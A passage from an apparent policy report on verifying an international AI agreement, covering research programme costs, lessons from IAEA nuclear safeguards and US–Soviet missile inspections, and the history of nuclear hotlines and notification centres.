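We base the cost of a research team on ARIA (2026), which offers Scaling Trust teams £100,000 to £3 million for projects of three to 18 months. We take the cost per staff member from the Institute's plan for CAISI, which would have 184 people and a budget of $84 million, or about $0.46 million per person including overheads.

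The figure for the pilot data centre is the least certain. RAND estimated that a proof-of-concept data centre designed to protect AI models from theft would cost $37 million to $50 million. A verifiable data centre has a different purpose, and the Institute points out that some verification equipment could give thieves more ways in. RAND's enterprise-scale version would cost $277 million to $345 million, and using the top of that range would raise the yearly total from $130 million to $230 million. The budget also leaves out electricity and repairs outside the research grants.

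Donated equipment could reduce the cash needed to $83 million a year, but the programme might still struggle to find enough people. At $0.46 million per person, 30 teams would employ about 130 researchers. With the other 40 staff, the programme would need about 170 people, more than three times as many as the Institute thinks now work in the field. It would therefore have to start smaller. A first year with ten teams and no competition or pilot data centre would cost about $63 million.

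*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes an NSF fellowship to train new researchers. It would cost about $40 million a year including research grants, or $5 million to $10 million as a pilot. The fellowship would cover AI security and reliability in general, so only some of its fellows would work on verification.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The illustrative $130 million is less than 0.02% of that, or about an hour and a half of spending. Vela's 1962 budget was about five times the $130 million at today's prices.

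These comparisons show that the United States could afford the programme, but not that it would be worth the money. In the earlier option calculation, there was a 10% chance that both governments would want an agreement, and early research raised the chance of having the tools in time from 10% to 50%. If three years of research cost C and an agreement is worth V, starting now is better than waiting when

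0.05V − C > 0.01V − 0.1C,

which means that V must be more than 22.5 times C. Three years at $130 million cost $390 million, so the agreement would have to be worth about $8.8 billion. Someone who fears a catastrophe from AI would put its value far higher, but others might not.

### National or joint research

The Institute would begin with an American programme because it thinks a quick start matters more than foreign approval. It concedes that US involvement could make other governments trust the tools less, and says that ideally those governments would join or at least observe the research.

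Starting sooner may not produce an earlier agreement. Suppose American engineers need three years to build a device and Chinese experts then need two more to test it. If the two countries instead spent a year negotiating a joint project, then tested the device together during the three years of building it, they would finish a year sooner. The American project would be faster only if the joint talks took more than two years, or if Chinese experts could test the finished device very quickly.

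Joint work would also give researchers access to more kinds of hardware. A power monitor trained on NVIDIA chips may fail on Chinese ones, which American laboratories might find hard to obtain. The Institute notes that Washington has approved sales to China of the NVIDIA H200, the chip that both Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp used, so Chinese researchers could repeat those experiments. But the Institute also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which could leave fewer chips that both countries can test.

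The two countries could agree on what a device must detect and test it together without sharing their backup instruments or intelligence methods.

Other countries could help the United States and China work together. The Institute suggests that an existing network of national AI institutes work with China on verification methods. The network has ten members, including the United States and Britain but not China. American and Chinese developers also use data centres in third countries, so a bilateral programme could produce tools that the host governments refuse to allow.

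### Open or classified research

Taylor argues for publishing tests of AI models, and some of his reasoning also applies to verification. Critics say publishing a test shows an adversary how to evade it. Taylor answers that the encryption methods protecting US government systems are public, and that people trust those methods because experts everywhere could attack them.

Encryption can stay secure after its design is published because it depends on a secret key. Recomputation is similar, because its only secret is which jobs the inspectors will pick. A power monitor is more vulnerable, because an operator who knows which pattern it detects can disguise a job more easily. The consortium could publish the designs and most test results, but keep random selections secret until the operator has submitted its records.

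The hardest case is a flaw that an intelligence agency finds while testing a device. The agency could report the flaw so that engineers can fix it, or keep it secret so that its own government could use it to cheat. Other governments would have reason to expect secrecy, so they would want to run their own tests even if the American programme published everything its engineers knew.

### Government or philanthropic control

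Philanthropists could run the consortium without any government and could probably start faster. Chinese researchers might also find it easier to work with a charity than with the US Commerce Department. The Institute still wants the US government involved because only governments know which agreements they might sign, and because companies may not cooperate closely without government pressure.

Prizes can combine the two. A 2010 American law lets a federal agency accept private money for a prize competition and have a non-profit run it, but the agency may not favour a company in return for a donation. That rule would matter here because the companies supplying money and machines might later have to install the winning devices. They would have a commercial interest in methods that are cheap and reveal little, which may not be the methods that catch the most cheating. If companies paid for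 the equipment, a funder could still keep them out of decisions on what counts as a violation and which devices pass.

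## How nuclear inspection bodies work and what an AI equivalent would face

Even a device that passes every test needs someone to install it, read it and decide what an odd result means. IAEA inspectors have done this work for nuclear material for more than half a century. The United States and Russia instead inspected each other's missiles directly.

### From declaration to conclusion

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) describes the process step by step.

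The government first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. It also gives the IAEA each facility's design, which inspectors compare with the building during and after construction. The operator, often a private power company, keeps accounts of the uranium and plutonium that enter, leave or stay, and the government passes these accounts to the IAEA.

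The IAEA measures possible losses in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think half or even an eighth of these amounts could be enough. The IAEA times its inspections to discover missing material before a state could finish a weapon. The goal is to detect missing highly enriched uranium within one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran. For less sensitive material, the goal can be three or twelve months.

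Seals and cameras reduce the number of visits inspectors need to make. After counting the plutonium cans in a store, an inspector can close it with a seal that shows any tampering and leave a camera running. If neither shows at the next visit that anyone has touched the cans, the earlier count is still valid. Inspectors also count, weigh, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They make some visits at random times, with as little as 24 hours' notice.

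Environmental sampling can reveal undeclared nuclear work. Processing uranium scatters microscopic particles, which inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran that its inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020.

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state. The strongest conclusion is that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, with no sign of undeclared material or activities. For 2025 the agency reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the necessary inspections, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

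If a state cannot or will not explain an anomaly, the IAEA's Board of Governors can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The Board can do this when the agency cannot verify that the material is still in peaceful use, even without proof that the state is building a bomb. In practice, the Board reserves referrals for serious cases.

### A worked plutonium account

Inspectors check an account with a simple sum:

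missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the month with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 210 kg left, but inspectors measure 203 kg. The 7 kg difference could be theft or measurement error.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg and inspectors investigate any gap above 4 kg. An honest plant would exceed that limit about 2% of the time, and a plant that had diverted 8 kg would exceed it about 98% of the time. The missing 7 kg therefore needs an explanation. At a larger plant, where the standard deviation was 4 kg, inspectors would have to raise the limit to 8 kg to avoid extra false alarms. They would then miss an 8 kg diversion half the time, so they would need seals, cameras or more frequent counts as well.

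How a thief takes the material also matters. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief could take 8 kg by emptying four cans or by removing 40 grams from every can. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four empty cans, inspectors must check 87 cans, which is practical only with a quick method such as weighing. Inspectors using a quick method might miss a 40-gram loss, but they could find it by measuring a few cans precisely. The IAEA therefore combines rough checks on many containers with precise checks on a random sample, and aims for a detection probability of 90–95% for the most sensitive material. AI inspectors could similarly put power meters on every rack and recompute a few jobs.

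### A small agency with borrowed laboratories

In October 2026 IAEA head Rafael Grossi gave the Security Council figures for the previous year, reported in Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, an average of about 38 inspectors a day, and checked more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. Safeguards covered about 250,000 significant quantities of material. Baker puts the verification budget at about $150 million in 2022. If spending is still near that level, it comes to just over $100,000 a year per location.

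Member states provide much of the IAEA's research through their own support programmes. The EU and its members contribute through such programmes and also give money and equipment. Australia's programme, which turned 45 in 2026 (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026), supplies technical expertise and practical help. National laboratories can therefore develop and test instruments that the IAEA does not have to fund.

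An AI inspection body could use the same arrangement, but much of the expertise is in the companies it would inspect. The Lowy Institute argues that a country without frontier laboratories, such as Australia, would be a more credible verifier because it has no companies of its own to favour and could not use a rival's secrets to improve a frontier model. It concedes that Australia's alliance with the United States would limit Beijing's trust. Australia's nuclear safeguards office already studies new verification techniques with universities and national research organisations. Australia's new AI Safety Institute has no verification mandate and no connection to the safeguards office.

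### Iraq's secret programme

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked what states had declared. Iraq accepted these inspections while running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited. The IAEA learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War.

The inspectors had been following rules not designed to find secret sites. Baker cites experts who think the negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find such sites and most states to lack the skill to build them. The negotiators also thought governments would refuse to let inspectors search more widely.

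After 1991 the IAEA began using powers it already had, such as environmental sampling. Wider access required a new agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must also report related work that involves no nuclear material, such as making the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any place in the country, with some limits. But each state must ratify the protocol separately, and some have not done so. The IAEA still depends on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look.

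### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and the first inspections exposed a false declaration. The government had said it separated a small amount of plutonium once. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, which chemists remove when they separate the plutonium. The amount of americium that has built up since shows roughly when the separation took place. The IAEA's samples pointed to several separations, so North Korea must have processed more plutonium than it had declared, but the samples could not show how much more.

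In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea was storing waste from this work. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. A 1994 agreement with the United States probably slowed the programme for several years, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Governments failed to stop the programme even though inspectors had caught the lie early.

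Baker finds no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that inspectors missed under the older rules. States seem to have avoided the places where inspectors were good at catching them. The Additional Protocol has no known major failure, but very few states have tested it.

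### Inspectors who cannot get in

Iran has not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026), published in November. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) puts Iran's stockpile before the attacks at about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month, but it has been unable to check this stockpile for 17 months.

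The IAEA's Board of Governors referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. Iran had told the agency in February that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards legally untenable (quoted in IAEA, 2026). Grossi answered that no state can suspend its obligations on its own. He also told the Security Council that monitoring the sites from outside cannot replace access.

The strikes on Iran hit facilities that it had declared, which may make governments reluctant to list their data centres. But intelligence agencies can find many large sites without a declaration, and nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear power facilities are.

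### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Under both treaties, each government gave the other a list of where its weapons were, and inspectors checked the lists by visiting a limited number of declared bases each year, up to 18 under New START.

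The inspectors mostly used simple methods, such as counting missiles, measuring them and reading serial numbers. To let foreign inspectors count the warheads on a missile, the host country opened the missile's front end and put a soft cover over the contents, which hid the warheads' design but not their number. Under the INF Treaty, each country could also station 30 monitors beside a missile factory in the other to check every outgoing object large enough to contain a banned missile. New START dropped this practice, reportedly because it cost a lot and added little.

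INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, apparently based on its own intelligence, and left the treaty in 2019. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the only extension the treaty allowed ended on February 5, 2026. Politics seems to have damaged the treaties more than poor detection did. Baker reports that neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than these treaties allowed.

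For AI, direct inspection between rivals may be a closer precedent than IAEA safeguards. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have only voluntary agreements with the IAEA, which does not have access to all their nuclear facilities. The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered only ten selected facilities across the five countries, according to JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency. So neither of the two frontier AI states has ever accepted the full IAEA system. China was not a party to the INF Treaty or New START, so it has much less experience than Russia of letting American inspectors into military sites.

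### What AI has in common with nuclear technology

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying AI development on large numbers of chips would be no worse than those states have already overcome. Nuclear plants and data centres both have legitimate uses, belong partly to private companies and contain secrets. States have nevertheless allowed inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs, and American and Russian officials have let each other's inspectors stand beside nuclear missiles. A data centre could similarly let inspectors count its chips without showing them its customers' work.

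The narrow supply chain for chips would give AI inspectors an advantage over nuclear inspectors. Many countries mine or process uranium, but only a handful of factories make advanced chips, so a register of chips could start there. Large data centres are also hard to hide because of the power they use and the heat they give off.

Inspections may also be affordable. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, excluding the cost of adding verification features to chips and any loss of speed. He made the estimate in 2023, mainly while working as a contractor for OpenAI, and companies have since installed far more chips.

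Baker also considers the difficulties one at a time. States overcame each of them in some nuclear agreement, but that doesn't show they could overcome all of them together in an AI agreement. Governments accepted nuclear inspections after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them, and Baker acknowledges that some AI dangers are more speculative. He proposes starting small. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors and similar facilities. They later expanded to all declared facilities, and then to the search for undeclared ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

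### Chips keep no trace of their past work

Nuclear material such as plutonium lasts for years, so inspectors can still check it after a long absence. If Iran let inspectors back in and they found all 440 kg of its enriched uranium, they could largely close a gap of many months in their monitoring. Inspectors who returned to a data centre after 17 months could count the chips but might have no reliable way to discover what the chips had computed, because a chip looks the same after a month on a forbidden training run as it does after a month of answering customers' questions. Uranium work also leaves particles behind, and Baker knows of no obvious AI equivalent.

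AI inspectors would therefore need continuous records, and any interruption could be serious. The 1991 START treaty let either side suspend nearly all inspections while it dispersed its forces in a crisis, and the other side could count the missiles again afterwards. In the report's example, a forbidden training run takes 5 million chip-hours, which is about three weeks on 10,000 chips or, at equal efficiency, two days on 100,000. Such a run could finish between monthly inspections or during a brief suspension.

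### A threshold that keeps moving

Experts disagree about exactly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the amount changes little over time. The compute needed for a dangerous AI model, by contrast, may fall tenfold or more each year, if the Institute for Progress is right about how fast software improves.

At the report's example site, with 21.6 million chip-hours available, inspectors would have to account for about 77% of them to rule out a hidden run of 5 million. If better software reduced the size of a dangerous run to 500,000 chip-hours after a year, they would have to account for 97.7%. After another year at the same rate, the figure would be 99.8%. Inspectors could therefore fall further behind each year even if they did their work equally well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose restricting dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. This could slow the fall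 in the size of a dangerous run, but a few researchers with laptops are much harder to find than a data centre.

Governments can be slow to close a loophole in inspection rules. States with very little nuclear material could sign a small quantities protocol with the IAEA, which excused them from most checks. The IAEA's Board tightened the standard text in 2005, but each state had to agree to the change. Almost 20 years later, JAEA's table still lists 15 states for which the IAEA could draw no conclusion because they had kept the old text. An AI threshold that took that long to change would be useless.

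### Copies, customers and borders

Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed, but no inspection could confirm that every copy of a trained model is gone. A model is a file, so a government could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy. An agreement would therefore do better to stop a forbidden model before its training finishes. Inspectors could also monitor the chips that a developer needs to run a model for millions of users, though some harmful uses need fewer chips.

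Private ownership is less novel, because the IAEA already inspects private power companies through their governments. But a large cloud data centre, unlike a nuclear plant, does confidential work for thousands of outside customers, some of whom may come from countries that have not joined the agreement. A developer could also split one training run among several companies or countries. Daley, in War on the Rocks, treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, because inspectors might see every part without recognising that they belong together.

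Inspected companies would also worry about competitors that escaped inspection. During the NPT negotiations, states without nuclear weapons feared that safeguards would disadvantage their nuclear industries. The nuclear powers eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. American and Chinese AI companies might likewise insist that inspections cover any foreign competitor able to train a comparable model.

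Other countries would want something in return. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully, and suggests that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe AI applications.

### Who would inspect the data centres

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to AI verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience overseeing people and monitoring physical sites, but they have never had to rely on a cryptographic proof about what a computer did. Baker finds no obvious nuclear equivalent to checking software or computer hardware. An AI inspection body would need people with expertise in both conventional inspection and these computing methods.

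Daley sketches such a body for an agreement between the United States and China. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare limited reports from these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access when it found inconsistencies. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

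An inspection body run jointly by two governments would combine the permanent staff of the IAEA with the equal status of the two sides under New START. It could deadlock if one government blocked an investigation of its own data centres. The agreement creating the body could avoid this by letting either side's experts start an inspection, within a yearly quota like New START's.

The secretariat would also need authority to adopt new instruments and lower the compute threshold without a new treaty. Baker found that the IAEA could introduce some new inspection technology by majority vote, while each state had to ratify wider access, which took years longer. Governments may hesitate to give technical staff so much power over their AI companies. They could limit that power by agreeing in advance on a formula, such as one that lowers the threshold each year in line with measured software improvements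 unless both governments vote to stop it.

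## How nuclear hotlines and notification centres have worked

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a test ban required, but they took only about six months to agree on a hotline. The hotline did not require either government to admit inspectors or give up a weapon. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) calls this agreement their first bilateral arms control agreement. Governments have since opened many other hotlines and notification centres, some of which carry thousands of messages a year. Others have failed when a government needed an answer.

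### Slow messages during the Cuban missile crisis

On October 26, 1962, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy and proposed a way out of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union would ship no more arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade, and Soviet military specialists would then have no reason to stay. According to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), a messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., or 9:43 a.m. in Washington. Embassy staff translated it and sent it in a cable marked 7 p.m. Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode the whole letter.

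Before Kennedy had replied to Khrushchev's first message, a tougher one arrived from Moscow, demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess which message reflected Soviet intentions. On October 28 Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy answered the broadcast, writing that "the official text has not yet reached me" (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

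Faster messages would probably have helped two leaders who both wanted to avoid war, but Thomas Schelling, a Harvard strategist who championed the hotline, also warned about haste. A slow exchange gives leaders time to reconsider, and an ambiguous message can let one of them back down without admitting it.

### A teleprinter, not a telephone

The United States proposed a direct link with the Soviet Union on December 12, 1962. The Soviet Union accepted on April 5, 1963, the two governments signed an agreement on June 20, and the link opened on August 30. The hotline has never carried speech, though films usually show it as a red telephone. It began as a set of teleprinters, which type out messages sent by telegraph.

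The hotline's designers chose text because a leader can easily misunderstand a remark that an interpreter translates on the spot. A written message gives the exact words, and advisers can study it before anyone answers. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each leader could use his own language precisely and each government could rely on its own translators. Washington gave Moscow four sets of teleprinter equipment for the Latin alphabet and received four sets for the Cyrillic alphabet, all with spare parts for a year.

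The hotline's main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. A radio link through Tangier was the backup. It was useful because a Danish bulldozer operator once cut the cable and a Finnish farmer once ploughed through it. If, hypothetically, the cable failed 2% of the time and the radio 5%, and their faults were independent, both would be down at once only 0.1% of the time.

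The two governments encrypted their messages with random keys on paper tape, using each key only once. The United States prepared the keys for its own messages and sent them to Moscow through the Soviet embassy in Washington, and the Soviet Union sent its keys to Washington through the American embassy in Moscow. This method let them encrypt the link without revealing the more sensitive techniques that protected their other communications.

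Operators tested the link every hour, the Americans in even hours and the Soviets in odd ones. They sent harmless passages, such as extracts from Shakespeare and Chekhov, and avoided anything the other side might take as a hint. Testing this often meant that faults would be noticed quickly and that the staff on duty were used to the equipment.

The US and Soviet governments deliberately sent few real messages over the hotline. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Hotline* explains that they did not want other business to make it less effective. With so few messages, any that arrived would get immediate attention. The Soviet government later asked the Carter administration not to send routine messages over it.

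### Reassurance and threats in 1967

The hotline carried news of Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. But the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* dates its first substantive message to June 5, 1967. War had broken out that morning between US-backed Israel and Soviet-backed Arab states. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the message at 7:47 a.m. Washington time, and it arrived at 7:59.

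The message arrived at the Pentagon. *Hot Line*, a page on The Liberty Incident, a website about the war, reports that Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had the line extended to the White House only after he learned this. If so, American operators had tested the link for almost four years before it reached the White House.

Johnson welcomed Kosygin's message and promised to use all American influence to end the fighting. The two leaders exchanged 20 messages during the war. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson used the hotline to explain that the American aircraft heading towards it were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flight for an American attack, which is close to the kind of misunderstanding the hotline was designed to prevent.

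People took much longer to handle hotline messages than the equipment took to transmit them. Notes on another *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) record that the president approved the text at 7:45 p.m., American operators sent it 38 minutes later, at 8:23, and it reached Moscow at 8:28. Soviet officials then had to translate it.

The leaders' messages could also fail to reflect what their diplomats were doing. According to the notes, the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson recalled that in the eight hours since Johnson's previous message, the Soviet representative at the United Nations had agreed to a simple cease-fire that Kosygin now wanted to avoid. Miller cites two historians who found that leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because hotline messages travelled faster than reports of the meeting.

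On June 10 Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if the fighting did not stop within hours. Johnson responded by moving the American fleet closer to Syria. The danger passed, partly because Israel had taken the territory it wanted and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. The two governments had not used it during the weeks of rising tension before the war, when there was more time to prevent the fighting.

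Later presidents also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he and a colleague drafted a hotline message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter used the hotline to send what he called the toughest message of his presidency.

Governments that have a hotline may still send their most important messages another way. The leaders used the hotline again during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, but the most dangerous Soviet message of that war came through the Soviet ambassador in Washington. On October 24 he passed on a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warning that Moscow might act alone to enforce a cease-fire. The United States put its forces on higher alert that night.

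### Faster and more durable equipment

On September 30, 1971, the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which avoided the long cable route across Europe, but the circuits did not start working until January 1978. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union kept each original circuit in service until both sides agreed to retire it, so the upgrade could not leave the two countries without a connection.

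The *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*, reached in July 1984, added fax machines to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The machines were working by 1986 and let leaders send messages much faster, along with maps and charts. A map can explain a troop movement more clearly than a page of text. Since January 2008 the two governments have used a dedicated computer network that carries email and has a chat function for the operators.

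None of this ensures that the link would survive a nuclear war, when leaders would need it to stop the fighting. The strategist Desmond Ball concluded in 1991 that the hotline could not survive a large nuclear exchange. He wrote before the hotline moved to email, but Miller reports similar concerns about modern command systems.

### Agreeing what to report

On the same day in 1971 that they agreed on the satellites, the two governments signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. It specified which events they had to report.

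Under the agreement, each government must immediately tell the other about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The government that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each must report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of war. A government that fears an attack therefore has an agreed reason to ask the other about it before responding. Each must also give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory towards the other.

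Under the accident rule, the sender must judge whether an incident could lead to war while still finding out what happened. A planned missile launch is much easier to define. On May 31, 1988, the two governments agreed to announce every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, whatever its direction, through the new Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (text reprinted in Russian Life, 2009).

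A launch notice must arrive at least 24 hours in advance and give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. The notice covers four days from the planned date, so a short delay does not require another message. Radar operators can then check any launch they detect against the list of announced ones. The rule for when to send a notice is simple, and the sender does not have to admit that anything has gone wrong.

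### Centres that test the line every two hours

Several dangerous misunderstandings in 1983 strengthened the case for a permanent office to exchange notices. In September, for example, Soviet warning equipment falsely signalled the launch of five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report the alarm as an attack. American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and help manage a crisis.

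The centres that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to on September 15, 1987, had a narrower job. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the Americans proposed wider roles but the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. The official commentary on the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) states that the centres have no crisis-management role. They mainly exchange notices that other agreements require, but either side can also send voluntary messages as a gesture of goodwill.

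The American centre opened in the State Department on April 1, 1988, and its Soviet counterpart opened in the Ministry of Defence. Each government decides how to staff its centre, and representatives of both must meet at least once a year. A directive held by the Reagan Library put the State Department in charge of daily work. It also had the Defense Department supply a military officer as deputy staff director, so the centre had people who understood both diplomatic and military messages.

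Duty officers translate incoming notices and pass them to the agencies that need them. The State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* lists six working languages. The officers use message formats that negotiators agreed in advance. Staff also test the Russian link every two hours by contacting a person at the other end, to check that the equipment works and that somebody is there to answer.

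FAS reports that the two centres exchanged 1,800 messages under two agreements in 1988, and that the American centre handled 15,000 notices under 20 agreements in 1997. Figures from the centre's director put the 2022 total at about 5,000, of which about half concerned conventional forces in Europe and another 2,073 came under New START. These counts show that the system is used, but they don't measure how many wars or false alarms it has prevented. Zhukov and Gottemoeller, a former American under secretary for arms control, acknowledge that there is little public evidence on this.

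Their best example comes from September 11, 2001. The United States was raising the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon's usual link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert, adding that "this is not directed at Russia". No agreement required the notice, but a secure line, staffed at both ends, was already in place.

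The channel has also survived the war in Ukraine, though it carries less information. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and the United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June. *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* (Hammer, 2023) reports that American officials expected Russian notices to fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level. Both centres still had staff that December, and the launch notices continued because they did not depend on New START. New START has now expired, so any similar duty to report the state of each side's nuclear forces would require a new agreement.

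### A line for cyber incidents

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for questions about cyber incidents of national concern. They chose the centres because these already had secure links and round-the-clock staff. A government that traced an attack to the other country could ask whether officials there knew about it, before deciding how to respond.

On October 31, 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration reportedly warned Russia about interfering in the vote. Accounts differ on whether it used the leaders' hotline or the cyber channel between the centres. Washington considered the interference deliberate and was not asking about a possible accident. The technology evidently worked, but the episode does not show whether either government would believe the other's denial.

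Cyber notices have remained rare. The American centre recorded 26 between 2017 and 2022, including those it exchanged through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, to which both countries belong. Governments may find it harder to agree on what to report about hacking than about missile launches. They often conduct secret cyber operations themselves, and a victim that asks about an incident can reveal what it knows.

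### What changed after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on April 26, 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radiation and checked whether their own plant was leaking. The Soviet government announced an accident only that evening. By then, other countries had lost more than two days that they could have used to start testing food and preparing advice for the public.

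Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force on October 27, 1986. It requires a country to notify others of an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross into another country and could affect safety there. The convention covers both military and civilian reactors, but reporting nuclear weapons accidents is voluntary.

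The duty has two stages. The country must first report the accident and give its nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location, either directly to the states that may be affected or through the IAEA. It must then promptly supply the information those states need to protect people, such as the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather and any protective measures. The first message can therefore go out before officials fully understand the accident. Each country also names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own open around the clock.

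The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 tested the second stage. Japan reported the accident quickly, so other governments did not have to detect it themselves. But many wanted clearer and faster information about the damaged reactors, and the IAEA depended heavily on what Japan told it. South Korea complained that it had received no warning before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea in April. Later that year, the IAEA's members asked the agency to provide its own analysis and forecasts in future emergencies, so that other countries would have more than the affected government's account.

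In autumn 2017, instruments across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that no country had reported releasing. French and German authorities traced the likely source to the southern Urals in Russia. Russian authorities denied that any of their nuclear plants was responsible. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to threaten health, so even a country that knew the source could have argued that the convention did not require it to notify others. A high threshold for notification prevents needless alarms, but it can also leave neighbouring countries to investigate a release on their own.

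Military secrecy created a different problem in August 2019, when an explosion during a weapons test at Nyonoksa in northern Russia killed at least five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. Several Russian stations in the CTBTO's monitoring network then stopped sending data. A Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary because the test ban treaty is not in force.

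### A notice that never reached the radar crews

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian Foreign Ministry beforehand, but the notice never reached the Ministry of Defence or its radar operators, who saw what might have been a missile fired from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin and his military leaders considered for several minutes whether to activate the briefcases they would use to order a nuclear strike.

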